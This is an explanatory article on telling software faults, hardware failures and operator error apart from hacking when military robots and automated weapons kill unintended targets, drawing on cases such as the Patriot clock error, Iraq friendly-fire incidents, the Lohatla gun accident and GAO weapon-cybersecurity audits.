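# Software fault or hacking? Investigating lethal errors by military robots

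## Weapon robots and the possible causes of a lethal error

A weapon robot is an armed machine that senses its surroundings, computes and acts with some independence. Examples include armed drones, ground vehicles, boats and automated guns. Their software can contain mistakes, and an enemy can sometimes tamper with it. When a weapon robot kills people its commanders never meant to attack, investigators have to ask whether it malfunctioned or somebody interfered with it.

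An army keeps a tracked robotic sentry vehicle at the edge of a forward base. It carries cameras, a thermal imager, a radar and an automatic grenade launcher. After dark, its software is allowed to fire without a human order inside a zone that the base staff have drawn on a map. A soldier in a control room watches the video and can stop the launcher. One night, six soldiers of the same army return from patrol by an unplanned route. The software labels them hostile, and the launcher fires a burst of four grenades. The soldier in the control room presses the stop button after the burst has begun, and two members of the patrol die.

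By the next afternoon the investigators have five suspicious facts and no explanation. Technicians installed new software nine days earlier. The thermal imager had just come back from repair. Nobody told the control room about the change of route. Other units in the area had complained all week about their satellite navigation. The radio link to the vehicle dropped for eleven seconds shortly before the first shot. Each fact suggests a different cause, and most are probably coincidences.

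### From sensor to fuze

Seven parts of the system contributed to what happened between the patrol's appearance and the explosions, and an error can arise in any of them.

- Sensors turn the scene into data. On the sentry vehicle these are the cameras, the thermal imager and the radar.
- Navigation works out where the robot is and which way it points, usually from satellite signals together with instruments on board that measure its own motion.
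- Target recognition picks objects out of the sensor data and gives each a label, such as "person" or "truck". A learned model, meaning software whose behaviour comes from training on examples, often does this work.
- Decision software applies rules to the labelled objects. It checks whether an object counts as hostile, whether it stands inside the permitted zone, and whether the robot may fire at once or only after a human approves.
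- The command link, normally a radio connection, carries orders from the control station to the robot and brings video and status reports back.
- Fire control aims the weapon and releases the shot.
- The fuze keeps the munition safe until after launch, then arms it (moves it into a state in which it can explode) and sets it off.

These parts need not all be in the vehicle. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, argues that targeting software should be treated as a weapon system in its own right, separate from the drone or munition that delivers the force. If some of that software runs on a server at headquarters, an investigator who examines only the vehicle may miss the computer where the error originated.

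An error in one part can also spread to others. If the navigation system places the sentry vehicle sixty metres from its true position, a patrol walking safely outside the firing zone may appear to be inside it. The decision software applies its rule correctly to the false position, fire control aims correctly, and the fuze works as it should. Two people are killed even though six of the seven parts worked correctly. Engineers call such parts tightly coupled because there is no slack between them, so a disturbance in one passes straight to the next. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) paper *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) warns that at least some autonomous weapons will probably be both tightly coupled and highly complex. In a complex system, many components share connections, and it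 may not be clear after a failure which of them went wrong.

### Five candidate causes

A software defect is a mistake in a program's design or code, made without hostile intent. The update that the technicians installed nine days before the shooting is an obvious place to look for one. Learned models make such mistakes harder to catch. Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, point out that even a small change to the training data can alter a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to detect. They add that armies have good reason to retrain their models on fresh battlefield data, and that proper testing can take longer than the developer needs to produce the next version. A robot may then be running a version that the testers have not finished checking.

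A hardware fault occurs when a mechanical or electrical part breaks or behaves wrongly. The fault can be small. If the repaired thermal imager sits two degrees off in its mount, every warm object in the picture appears slightly to one side of its real position. At a distance of several hundred metres, that may be enough to make a patrol appear on the wrong side of a line on a map.

Operator error covers mistakes by the people who plan, set up and supervise. Somebody should have passed on the change of route, and the soldier at the screen might have stopped the vehicle sooner. But an operator's mistake can be hard to separate from a design fault. In April 2016 UNIDIR asked a group of experts how autonomous weapons could fail, and the resulting list includes automation bias (the habit of accepting a machine's output without checking it), poor training and poor interface design. If the display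 showed six red "hostile" symbols with no indication of doubt, the soldier's mistake originated in the display's design.

When a robot's sensors are deceived, its parts and programs work correctly but receive false signals. The usual method is spoofing, which means sending a fake signal that the receiver processes as real. A decoy does something similar to a camera or radar. Jamming, which drowns out a radio signal so that the receiver loses it, fits this category a little less well because it removes true information without adding anything false. The complaints about satellite navigation around the base are consistent with either spoofing or jamming.

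Compromise means changing or controlling a robot's software, settings or commands without authorisation. An intruder might redraw the firing zone, insert altered code into an update, or send the robot a forged order. Investigators need to distinguish compromise from deception, which leaves the owner's program and settings unchanged. A compromise puts something into the system that did not come from the owner, even if it is only a single command.

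A lethal error can also fall outside these five causes, because two programs can each work properly and still produce a disaster together. In *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a 2017 paper for UNIDIR, Vignard describes a harmless case in which two booksellers in an online marketplace used automatic pricing programs that reacted to each other. Both programs followed their own rules, but the price of a biology textbook that normally sold for under $40 rose to over $23 million before anyone noticed. Vignard worries that weapon systems from different suppliers could interact in the same way, possibly causing friendly fire. One can count such a case as a design defect of the combined system, but it is then hard to say which program contains the defect. Vignard also notes that an adversary could trigger such an interaction deliberately, which makes the distinction between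 malfunction and attack less clear.

### Trigger and underlying weakness

A software fault and a hack usually don't rule each other out, because an attacker who gets into a computer has typically found a mistake that the programmers left there. Most people who hear about the sentry vehicle will want to know which of the two it was, but the answer may be both. Vignard notes that security specialists even use the same word, "exploit", for a flaw that is open to attack and for the software that takes advantage of it.

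Suppose a fault in the sentry vehicle's new software makes the vehicle reload a stored map of friendly positions whenever the radio link drops and comes back, without checking how old the map is. This does no harm for nine days because the link never drops while a patrol is out. Then the link drops for eleven seconds during a patrol, and the vehicle loads a map from the previous evening and no longer lists six soldiers as friendly.

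A truck parked in front of the antenna may have interrupted the link. An enemy crew may also have jammed it just to be a nuisance, without knowing about the defect. Or an enemy who had studied a stolen copy of the software may have jammed the link to trigger the defect just as the patrol came into range. The coding error is the same in all three cases, and most of what the vehicle recorded probably is too. The deaths are an accident if the truck blocked the signal, but an attack if the enemy deliberately exploited the defect. The case of the crew that didn't know about the defect falls somewhere in between, and there is no good everyday word for it.

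The trigger is the event that set off the failure that night, and the underlying weakness is the standing condition that let the trigger have a lethal effect. The patrol would have walked home if the interruption had not occurred, or if the code had not contained the mistake that turned a minor annoyance into a lethal failure. An account of the cause should therefore include both. Security specialists call a weakness a vulnerability when an attacker could make use of it, and a vulnerability is very often an ordinary software defect that somebody hostile has noticed.

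Accidents and attacks have much the same structure, because both need a weakness and a trigger. In an accident, the trigger is an unusual input or sequence of events that the testers never tried. The failure is an attack if a hostile person deliberately supplied the trigger or planted the weakness. An investigator can therefore find both a hack, which mostly concerns the trigger, and a defect, which concerns the weakness.

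Vignard holds that all systems have vulnerabilities that someone could exploit, and that a completely invulnerable weapon is unlikely ever to exist. If so, pointing to a weakness seems to explain very little by itself. Investigators who search any robot hard enough will find some defect, but that does not show that the defect contributed to the deaths. They have to show that the defect, together with a specific trigger, caused the fatal shots.

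Some attacks involve no programming mistake. A thief with a valid password or a bribed technician uses the system's functions as designed, and a jammer relies on the physics of radio. The weakness in these cases lies in an organisation's practices or in the nature of the signal, so reading the code will not reveal it.

An attacker may also exploit a flaw unknown to the developers (a zero-day exploit), hide the means of attack in the system and activate it much later without warning. Vignard raises this possibility for autonomous weapons in particular. Investigators therefore cannot rule out hacking just because they find no suspicious network activity from the night of the shooting. The flaw also remains a danger after the incident, because vehicles of the same class generally run the same code and probably share it, whether or not an enemy helped cause the first deaths.

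### How the Pentagon defines failure

The main American policy on these weapons does not separate faults from attacks either. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) defines a failure as an "actual or perceived degradation or loss of intended functionality", or the system's inability to perform as intended or designed. Its list of possible causes, which the department notes is not complete, consists of human error, faulty interaction between people and machines, malfunctions, degraded communications, "software coding errors", "enemy cyber-attacks", infiltration of the industrial supply chain, jamming, spoofing, decoys, and unanticipated situations on the battlefield.

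This wording has changed little since the first version of the directive, issued in November 2012. UNIDIR quoted almost the same list from that version in 2016, and Human Rights Watch (2023) remarked on the repetition when the 2023 version came out. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026) gave January 2023 as the date of the latest update. CSIS reports that a presidential memorandum then ordered a new version on 5 June 2026, due within 90 days, and a review every year after that. The deadline passed in early September, but no replacement text appears to have become public. Wood and Hamilton, writing on 23 September, still described the directive's review process in the present tense. The 2023 definition is therefore the latest known one, though the department could have revised it without releasing the new text.

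The single list makes sense for a designer. The directive is meant to reduce "unintended engagements", which the Department of Defense defines as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. A rule that stops the vehicle from firing on old data protects the patrol equally well from a parked truck and an enemy jammer. The department also accepts that some risk will remain. To the department, minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while the weapon still does its job. Because the policy allows for some lethal errors without enemy involvement, such an error is not by itself a sign of an attack.

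The definition is much less useful to an investigator, because saying that the sentry vehicle suffered a "failure" rules out none of the possible causes. UNIDIR adopted the 2012 definition and called a failure an "accident" whenever it leads to unintended harm to humans. Read literally, this makes even a killing that a hacker planned for months an accident, because only the intention of the robot's owner counts.

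The Department of Defense directive supports investigations by requiring technologies and data sources that the relevant personnel can audit. It also requires protection against tampering. How strict both requirements are depends on how severe the consequences of an unintended engagement or outside interference could be. An American version of the sentry vehicle would also need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding, unless the deputy secretary waived the requirement. It would not qualify for the exemption for supervised weapons that defend bases, because it selects people as targets and the exemption covers only weapons that select equipment.

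### What happened, and who did it

Investigators of the sentry vehicle have two tasks, which public debate after an incident tends to confuse. Cause finding establishes why the robot failed, for example because it reloaded an old map after its link dropped. Actor attribution establishes who carried out an attack, if there was one, such as a particular state's military unit that jammed the link.

Finding the cause of a lethal error and identifying an attacker are separate tasks, and investigators can succeed at one without the other. Engineers may prove that someone altered the vehicle's settings but never learn who did it. An intelligence service might identify a crew that was jamming satellite signals near the base that week, and the crew might even boast of causing the deaths, even though a misaligned thermal imager caused them.

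A mistake about the cause leads the army to repair the wrong thing. If it blames an intruder and changes its passwords and radio keys, the defect stays in every vehicle that runs the same software, and one of them may kill another patrol the next time a truck is in front of an antenna. If it blames a defect when an intruder had changed the firing zone, it will correct some code and send the vehicles back out with the intruder still in the network. If the army is wrong about who was responsible, it may retaliate against a state that did nothing. The legal consequences also depend on who was responsible.

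The people who offer explanations also sometimes have a stake in the answer. A manufacturer would rather blame a foreign intelligence service for hacking its product than admit to a programming mistake, such as failing to check a date. The commander who approved the vehicle may also prefer that explanation. An enemy may claim a hack it did not carry out, or deny one it did. This is a reason for investigators to start with a rough probability for every candidate cause and update those probabilities using evidence from the vehicle before anyone names a culprit.

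## Lethal errors without an attacker

To recognise a hack, investigators need to know what an ordinary failure looks like. The best-documented failures come mostly from air defence, which armies automated early because a crew may have only a minute to react to an incoming missile. None of the official inquiries described here blamed a hacker.

### The Patriot clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks near Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. The Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure* reported that another 97 people were wounded. A battery of Patriots, American surface-to-air missiles, was guarding the nearby air base but never fired. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the General Accounting Office, which investigates for the US Congress, traced the failure to the way the battery's computer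 handled time.

When the radar detects something that could be a Scud, the computer uses the object's velocity and the time of the last detection to predict where a Scud would be when the radar next looks. The radar then searches only the range gate, a small window around that position. If it finds an object there, the system confirms it as a Scud and keeps tracking it. If the prediction is wrong, the window is empty and the system has no target to fire at.

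The battery's clock counted tenths of a second since start-up, in whole numbers, and the computer multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 has no finite form, just as one third has none in decimals. It runs 0.000110011001100... and never ends. The computer's registers (small stores for numbers in use) held only 24 bits, so it kept 0.00011001100110011001100 and dropped the rest. The dropped part comes to about 0.000000095, as the University of Toronto's *Two disasters caused by computer arithmetic errors* shows. After 100 hours the clock has counted 100 × 60 × 60 × 10 = 3,600,000 tenths of a second, and

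3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds.

GAO calculated how the error grew with running time:

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The range gate's shift in metres depends on the Scud's assumed speed. GAO's figures imply about 2,000 metres per second. The University of Toronto page uses 1,676, which gives a shift of roughly 575 metres after 100 hours. The difference hardly matters, because the Patriot lost its target once the shift reached half the range gate, after about 20 hours.

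In *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (July 1992), the computer scientist Robert Skeel pointed out a gap in this explanation. Tracking a missile depends on the time between two radar pulses. If both clock readings are 0.34 seconds slow, the error almost vanishes when the computer subtracts one from the other. Skeel reports that, according to further inquiries, programmers adapting the Patriot to fast ballistic missiles had written a more accurate conversion routine but inserted it in only some of the half-dozen or so places where the program needed it. The old rounding error had been fairly harmless, but now the computer was subtracting a less accurate time from a more accurate one, which left the full 0.34 seconds in the answer.

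The Army knew about part of the problem two weeks before the attack. On 11 February its Patriot office received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours. Officials released corrected software on 16 February, but they assumed that nobody ran a battery for that long and did not work out when a battery would stop tracking targets. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and would have reset the clock to zero. The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours, and the corrected software arrived the day after the attack.

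The warning came from Israel because Israeli commanders had attached data recorders to their Patriots. American commanders did not use theirs, fearing that a recorder might shut the system down. GAO could still check the Army's explanation by studying the program, including selected machine instructions, so the finding is about as solid as such findings get. Even with a correct clock, a Patriot might not have saved the 28 soldiers, since, as Skeel notes, there were serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

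### Patriots against friendly aircraft

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries made the opposite error and shot at their own side. On the night of 22 March, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. The battery's display had shown the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, heading straight for the crew.

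The British board of inquiry found that the computer had applied its classification rules correctly (Ministry of Defence, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, 2004). The rules were very broad because they covered many kinds of anti-radiation missile from around the world, and a jet descending towards its airfield happened to satisfy them. The board thought the rules should have been much tighter, to match the missiles Iraq was known to have.

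Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment is meant to catch such a mistake. A ground station sends a coded signal, and a friendly aircraft replies automatically. The Tornado did not reply. The board concluded that the aircraft's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments might not show. A check before engine start had found nothing wrong. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery did not have it loaded. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, and it could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery.

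The decision then fell to the crew, who had about a minute to make it. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but gave them little practice in spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. They followed the rules of engagement, which the board listed as one of eight contributory factors.

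US Central Command gave a shorter explanation, reported in the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). It said that the Patriot misidentified the jet because the jet's IFF failed, and that the crew were not negligent. This is compatible with the British findings, but it places the fault in a British aircraft and omits the American classification rules, so someone who read only this explanation would have a different idea of what needed fixing.

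On 2 April, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which also recorded it as a missile. Seconds later a second battery made the same mistake. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the matching reports made everyone more confident, and the centre ordered two missiles launched. Central Command took more than 20 months to release its report, and the public summary did not explain what had fooled the operators.

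The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the whole campaign. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. At that ratio, even a classifier that mistook only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile would produce about four false alarms alongside the nine real attacks. The board found that the encrypted IFF performed very poorly, as exercises had already shown, and that batteries shared too little information about what was in the air. It also criticised the batteries' largely automatic operation, which suited heavy missile attacks better than airspace crowded with friendly aircraft.

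The board conceded that there was often too little data to establish exactly what had failed. According to the Select Committee on Public Accounts' *Twenty-First Report*, the British inquiry into the Tornado took 12 months, partly because the American technical data was hard to obtain in a format that British systems could use.

Mistakes of this kind still happen. According to Janes, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook a US Navy F/A-18F for an anti-ship missile and shot it down over the Red Sea on 22 December 2024. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that investigators found the officer directing the watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes, although word of possible friendly fire had spread on board.

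### The gun at Lohatla

In the South African case, the software was suspected at first, but the eventual explanation was a broken mechanical part. On 12 October 2007, eight twin-barrelled 35-millimetre anti-aircraft guns stood in a row, 20 metres apart, at the army's training centre in Lohatla. The gun at the right-hand end jammed. After technicians repaired it and firing resumed, it swung left and fired along the row, killing nine soldiers and injuring 15.

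An army spokesman said at first that people assumed a mechanical problem. But IOL's *9 killed in army horror* reported that he also described the gun as "computerised" and said it had "opened fire uncontrollably". ITWeb then reported that the defence force was investigating a possible software glitch. It quoted Richard Young, an engineer whose company had worked on upgrades to these guns in the 1990s. Young had seen a gun go out of control several times during firing trials and could not believe that the cause was purely mechanical. Defence commentator Helmoed-Römer Heitman warned that if a computer error was responsible, people might never find out why it happened.

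Defence minister Mosiuoa Lekota told parliament that the guns were in manual mode that day, which made a software cause less likely. In manual mode, the crew aims the gun and clamps the barrel in position. He said that computerised limits on its movement apply only in electric mode (*M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*, 2007).

In January 2008 the board of inquiry blamed a mechanical failure, a broken connection between the gearbox that turns the gun and the lever that selects hand or motor drive. *Lekota* (Semono, 2008) reports that ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins, and that the manufacturer had not told South Africa about an earlier pin failure on a similar gun in another country. A separate police investigation also found a mechanical error, according to *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008).

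The physical evidence decided the matter, and it looks strong. A broken part on the gun and similar damage elsewhere in the fleet are much better evidence than an engineer's memory of trials a decade earlier. It remains unclear why nothing stopped the gun from turning. Young argued that end-stops, which block a gun from swinging outside its permitted arc, must have been missing, and called this negligence. The official finding was that there had been no negligence.

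Outsiders have had trouble checking what happened. According to Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha Report*, a later minister confirmed that the report was complete, but said the head of the defence force would brief her on it personally if she asked. Even the length of the burst is uncertain. Lekota's written statement gives 15 to 20 shots in under a second, the Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) reports that he said an eighth of a second, and Engelbrecht gives eight shells in two seconds.

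### Defects in drone autopilots

Inquiries like these begin after people have died, but researchers can also look for defects beforehand. This is easier with PX4 and ArduPilot, two widely used autopilots, because their code is public. The teams described here did not test armed robots, but such robots need the same basic functions, such as holding a course and stopping on command.

*RVFUZZER* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2019) looked for input validation bugs, where the software fails to reject a dangerous setting because the check is missing or uses the wrong limits. ArduPilot, one of the autopilots tested, has 247 adjustable control settings, and operators can change many of them by radio during a flight. The team ran each autopilot in a simulator while varying the settings and the wind. They measured the average gap between the controller's target and what the vehicle did, and treated a large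 gap as loss of control. They found 89 bugs, 87 of them new. By the time they published, the developers had confirmed eight and fixed seven. In some cases the official specification listed a dangerous value as safe.

Those counts are seven years old. *Mission (Im)Possible* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 105 previously unknown logic flaws in the same two autopilots. Such flaws often arise when parts of a program each look reasonable but use different information.

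In PX4, for example, correcting the altitude of a drone's home position during flight can leave the drone circling indefinitely. Suppose home is set at 100 metres above sea level and the next waypoint is 50 metres above home, so the drone flies to 150 metres. During the flight, the operator corrects the home altitude to 120 metres. The steering code keeps the old target of 150 metres, but the code that checks for arrival now uses 170 metres. The drone reaches its steering target, fails the arrival check, and can keep circling there.

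Another flaw in PX4 occasionally makes a drone ignore an order to pause its mission, because two modules do not properly coordinate their use of a shared value. On a weapon robot, the ignored order could be one meant to prevent an attack.

Such flaws are hard to find because the program usually keeps running. Liang and colleagues first used conventional analysis to trace each command through more than six million lines of code. Language models then proposed possible flaws, wrote and ran tests in a simulator, and checked the resulting logs. The researchers confirmed the 105 flaws by hand. In a preliminary trial on the altitude flaw, GPT-5.4 found it every time when given only the relevant code, but none of the four models tested did when given the full source files.

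### Drone boats out of control

American drone boats had two accidents during tests in 2025. The boats belonged to Replicator, a Pentagon programme to field thousands of drones quickly, and carried no live ammunition.

In June 2025 a support vessel was towing a drone boat out of a Californian harbour when the drone's autonomy software switched on. The software was programmed to keep the drone 80 metres from every other object, but the drone was still tied to the towboat. The drone sped off, swerved back and forth and capsized the towboat, throwing the captain into the water. He escaped without serious injury. A safety investigation found that an operator on the dock had accidentally sent a command that unlocked autonomous mode. This account comes from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, quoted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled...* (2026). The AI Incident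 Database (2026) instead attributes the accident to a combination of human error and software failures, including communication breakdowns between the boat's own systems and the autonomy software.

"Operator error" seems an incomplete description. One mistaken message was enough to start the boat, and the towboat captain had no way to take control of it. The remedies also included changes to the boats, which got a physical button to block accidental commands and a clearer display of the mode they were in.

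The following month, a drone boat stalled during another Navy test. As officials tried to fix a software glitch, a second drone boat ran into it and vaulted over its deck, according to Reuters. The Pentagon did not answer questions about the cause of the accidents. Dawn (2025), citing unnamed sources, reported that the Pentagon had by then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the boats. The pause is weak evidence about what caused either accident, though it may suggest that officials were unhappy with the software.

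### How to recognise a defect

A software defect tends to recur under the same conditions, so investigators can look for one by running the recorded inputs through the software again. But it is hard to know which conditions matter. At Dhahran, the failure depended on the time since the last restart, so a technician who restarted the Patriot battery before testing it would have found nothing wrong. The pause flaw in PX4 depends on tiny differences in timing, so the same flight might go well many times before it goes badly. A failure that investigators cannot reproduce may therefore still come from a software defect. Reproducing a failure does not prove that software caused it either, because a bent bracket or a setting that an intruder changed can also cause the same failure every time.

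A software defect is present in every unit that runs the same version. If only robots with the latest update fail, the update is a likely cause. But a shared defect need not make every unit fail. Patriot's designers expected batteries to move after a few hours, and a battery used that way would never have run long enough to lose track of a Scud. A pattern of failures across a fleet can also have a mechanical cause, such as the sheared pins in ten South African guns. If an attacker slipped altered code into an official update, that code would also reach every unit that installed the update.

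Finally, investigators can often find a defect in the code. This is strong evidence if they can also show how the defect caused the failure, which takes care. At Dhahran, the shortened value of 0.1 was a real error, and it matched the clock error almost exactly. But it could not have misled the tracking without the incomplete software change that Skeel described. In the Tornado case, investigators might have found no coding mistake, because the problem was that the rules were too broad.

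Even when a defect clearly caused a crash, someone may have triggered it deliberately. Kim and colleagues point out that an attacker could exploit an input validation bug with a single ordinary-looking command that the autopilot would accept as valid. A rogue operator could do the same and claim to have followed the specification.

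## Breaking in through radio links, networks and suppliers

An attacker who knows of a defect in a weapon robot still needs a way to reach it. A forged order has to arrive over a channel that the robot accepts, and altered code has to get onto its computer. An attacker could get into the sentry vehicle at the forward base in five ways: through the command link, the control station, the technicians' maintenance and update equipment, the parts and programs that the maker bought from other companies, or people who already have access.

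### Five ways in

The command link is the easiest to reach, because anyone with a suitable transmitter in range can send signals to the vehicle's antenna. Making the vehicle obey is harder, because the attacker must know how the messages are built and, on a protected link, the secret key. An attacker who succeeds might be able to redraw the firing zone or drive the vehicle away, and one who only listens might see the video. Encryption scrambles messages so outsiders cannot read them. Authentication adds a short code calculated from the message and the secret key. The vehicle repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the codes differ. A counter inside each message lets the vehicle reject a real order that an attacker has recorded and sent again. None of these measures stops jamming, because a jammer does not need the vehicle to accept its signals.

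An intruder in the control station does not need to break the encryption, because the station will encrypt and authenticate a false order just like a real one. The intruder may also be able to change what the operator sees. An attacker can get in over a network, often through a less protected computer, or by entering the building. The Pentagon's test office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), sponsors teams that try to get into secure facilities in person. According to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), they carried out nine such missions in fiscal year 2025 and found weaknesses at several sites that gave access to the computers. Armies can separate the station from other networks, limit what each account may do, and require a second person to confirm dangerous orders. They can also check every request, even from inside the network, an approach called zero trust.

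Attackers can use maintenance to get into robots that have no network connection. A technician's laptop or memory stick can carry altered code past radio defences, much as Stuxnet, a program that damaged Iranian centrifuges, got into an isolated plant. The change can last for months, and if it enters an official update, it spreads to the whole fleet. The main defence is a digital signature. The developer signs each update with a secret key, and the robot will not install anything whose signature does not match. But a signature only shows who signed the code. If an intruder changes the code on the developer's computers before it is signed, the robot will still install it.

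This is why DOT&E recommends testing the "software factories" where developers build and assemble programs. In every annual report since fiscal year 2022, it has asked for a security assessment of the software supply chain behind the newer version of the Air Operations Center, the system the US Air Force uses to direct air campaigns. The Air Force did not test that supply chain in 2025 either.

To attack through a supplier, a foreign intelligence service has to get a person, a part or a piece of code into a company or a public software project, perhaps years before anyone builds the robot. If it succeeds, every unit may have the same hidden weakness. Hostile suppliers can also tamper with goods physically, for example by hiding explosives in them. Buyers can inspect parts, keep a list of every program they use, and limit what a bought-in part can access. But inspection can miss sabotage,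 because a modern chip has too much circuitry to check by eye and a deliberate flaw in code can look like an ordinary mistake.

Insiders already have access that other attackers must gain. A malicious technician can use any function their account allows, and may know which alarms nobody reads. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) uses a Pentagon distinction between insiders, who have both permission to use a system and physical access to it, and "near-siders", who have only physical access, such as visitors touring a warship. Testers found that one weapon was adequately protected against remote attackers but not against insiders and near-siders. Vetting staff, limiting their permissions, keeping records they cannot edit and encrypting messages inside the system all help. In another weapon, an ordinary user could read an administrator's password because internal messages were unencrypted.

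An intruder usually needs more than access to make a weapon robot kill the wrong people. Someone who can watch the sentry vehicle's video still has to find a path to the firing zone, the target labels or the launcher, and understand how these parts work together. States may therefore spend a long time on espionage before they attempt an attack. Disruption takes much less knowledge. In some tests GAO reviewed, just scanning a weapon's computers (probing them to see what responds) caused parts of the system to shut down. If the sentry vehicle reloads an old map whenever its link drops, an attacker could cause deaths just by interrupting the link.

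### The 2018 audit

The best-known public evidence on how well the barriers work comes from the same audit by GAO (now the Government Accountability Office). The auditors read reports of security tests that Pentagon teams had carried out on selected weapons between 2012 and 2017, but did not attack any weapons themselves. They also interviewed officials from all the military test organisations, the National Security Agency and nine weapon programmes.

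GAO concluded that nearly all the major programmes tested in those years had vulnerabilities serious enough to endanger a mission. In one test, two people took an hour to get into a weapon system and a day to gain full control of it. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Several weapons contained commercial or open-source software that still had its default password, which the testers could look up on the internet. One team took over the operators' terminals and watched their screens live, and another displayed a message with instructions to insert two quarters to continue.

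Programmes often failed to fix flaws that testers had found. One test team learned that the programme had corrected only one of the 20 vulnerabilities from an earlier assessment, and used the same ones to take control again. Programme officials said that they had identified a solution but that for some reason nobody had implemented it, and they blamed the contractor.

The findings about detection matter more for an investigator. One team restarted a weapon's computers to imitate an attack, and the operators suspected nothing because unexplained crashes were normal. Another team worked for several weeks without anyone noticing. On one system, software correctly detected the intruders, but the operators ignored its warning light because it was always red. In several tests, the logs recorded the attack but nobody read them. The soldier watching the sentry vehicle might also have ignored an eleven-second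 loss of the link. The crew's failure to notice anything odd is therefore very weak evidence against a hack, but unread logs may be very useful.

The audit does not measure how likely an enemy would be to hack a particular weapon. GAO selected the tests and programmes. It also kept the weapons' names secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them was a robot. Most of the weapons were still in development, and their makers may have fixed the flaws before delivery. Some programme officials also complained that the testers had more information and access than a real enemy would.

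Other limits suggest that the tests understated the risk. Most lasted between a few days and a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours with the system, whereas a determined state could spend years. The teams mostly used simple or moderately advanced techniques. They could not attack one contractor's company network even though the weapon depended on it, and the tests did not cover counterfeit parts. A Pentagon test official told the auditors that the time it takes to crack a password is not a useful measure of security, since a determined state would not care whether it took hours or days. The striking figures are best read as proof that some basic protections were missing.

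### Later audits and Pentagon tests

GAO (2021) reported that the Pentagon was testing the security of its weapons more often than before. But some contracts contained no security requirements when officials signed them, and only vague ones were added later. Contractors have to deliver only what their contracts require, so these programmes had weak grounds for making them fix the gaps that testers found.

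In fiscal year 2025, DOT&E assessed whether 12 systems could survive enemy action, and found that six could, two partly could and four could not. It attributed the failures mainly to weaknesses against cyberattack. Over the previous nine years, 40 of 132 systems had passed, or 30 percent. The rise to 50 percent could be due to chance, because if the true pass rate were still 30 percent, at least six of 12 systems would pass about one time in eight. The assessment also covers physical threats such as missiles, so the results don't measure security against hacking alone.

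Another hopeful sign in the same report is that the Pentagon's red teams, which play the enemy in exercises, are finding it harder to break in and stay in. These exercises mostly test the networks of military commands, which may be better defended than the computer inside a vehicle. DOT&E also wants more resources for the red teams, so a lack of resources may explain part of their difficulty.

Many new weapons are not being tested for security in time. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that fewer major programmes than a year earlier had completed security assessments before the decisions they were meant to inform. Of 19 faster-track programmes, which are meant to take no more than five years, only four had done the recommended assessments on time or planned to. Most programmes also had no zero trust strategy. Some gave reasonable explanations, such as that their system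 had no network connection, though that would not protect it from an infected maintenance laptop.

Late testing matters because flaws are harder to fix once production has begun. The programme to give the B-52 bomber a new radar plans to hold two important security tests after production starts, though GAO notes that Pentagon guidance recommended holding them during development. A military that finds a flaw then must delay the weapon, pay to change finished units, or accept the risk.

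Little public information exists on how well uncrewed military aircraft would withstand cyberattack. According to DOT&E's *MQ-4C Triton*, the US Navy has put five newer versions of this large surveillance drone into service without operational tests of how well they perform, and the assessment of how the drone would withstand cyberattack is classified. DOT&E's *MQ-25® Stingray Carrier Based Unmanned Aerial System (CBUAS)* finds too little data to judge the MQ-25, a drone that refuels other aircraft. The clearest public verdict is on the MQ-8C, a robotic helicopter, which DOT&E called "not cyber survivable", as quoted in Defense Daily's *DOT&E Reports MQ-8C Fire Scout Not Operationally Effective*. These support aircraft are only a rough guide to armed robots, though both depend on radio links and control stations.

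Information about weapons' flaws may become even scarcer. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports GAO's finding that staff cuts since May 2025 have limited how widely and thoroughly DOT&E can oversee weapons. If the number of known flaws falls over the next few years, it will be hard to tell whether that reflects better weapons or less testing oversight.

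### Commercial autopilots and imported robots

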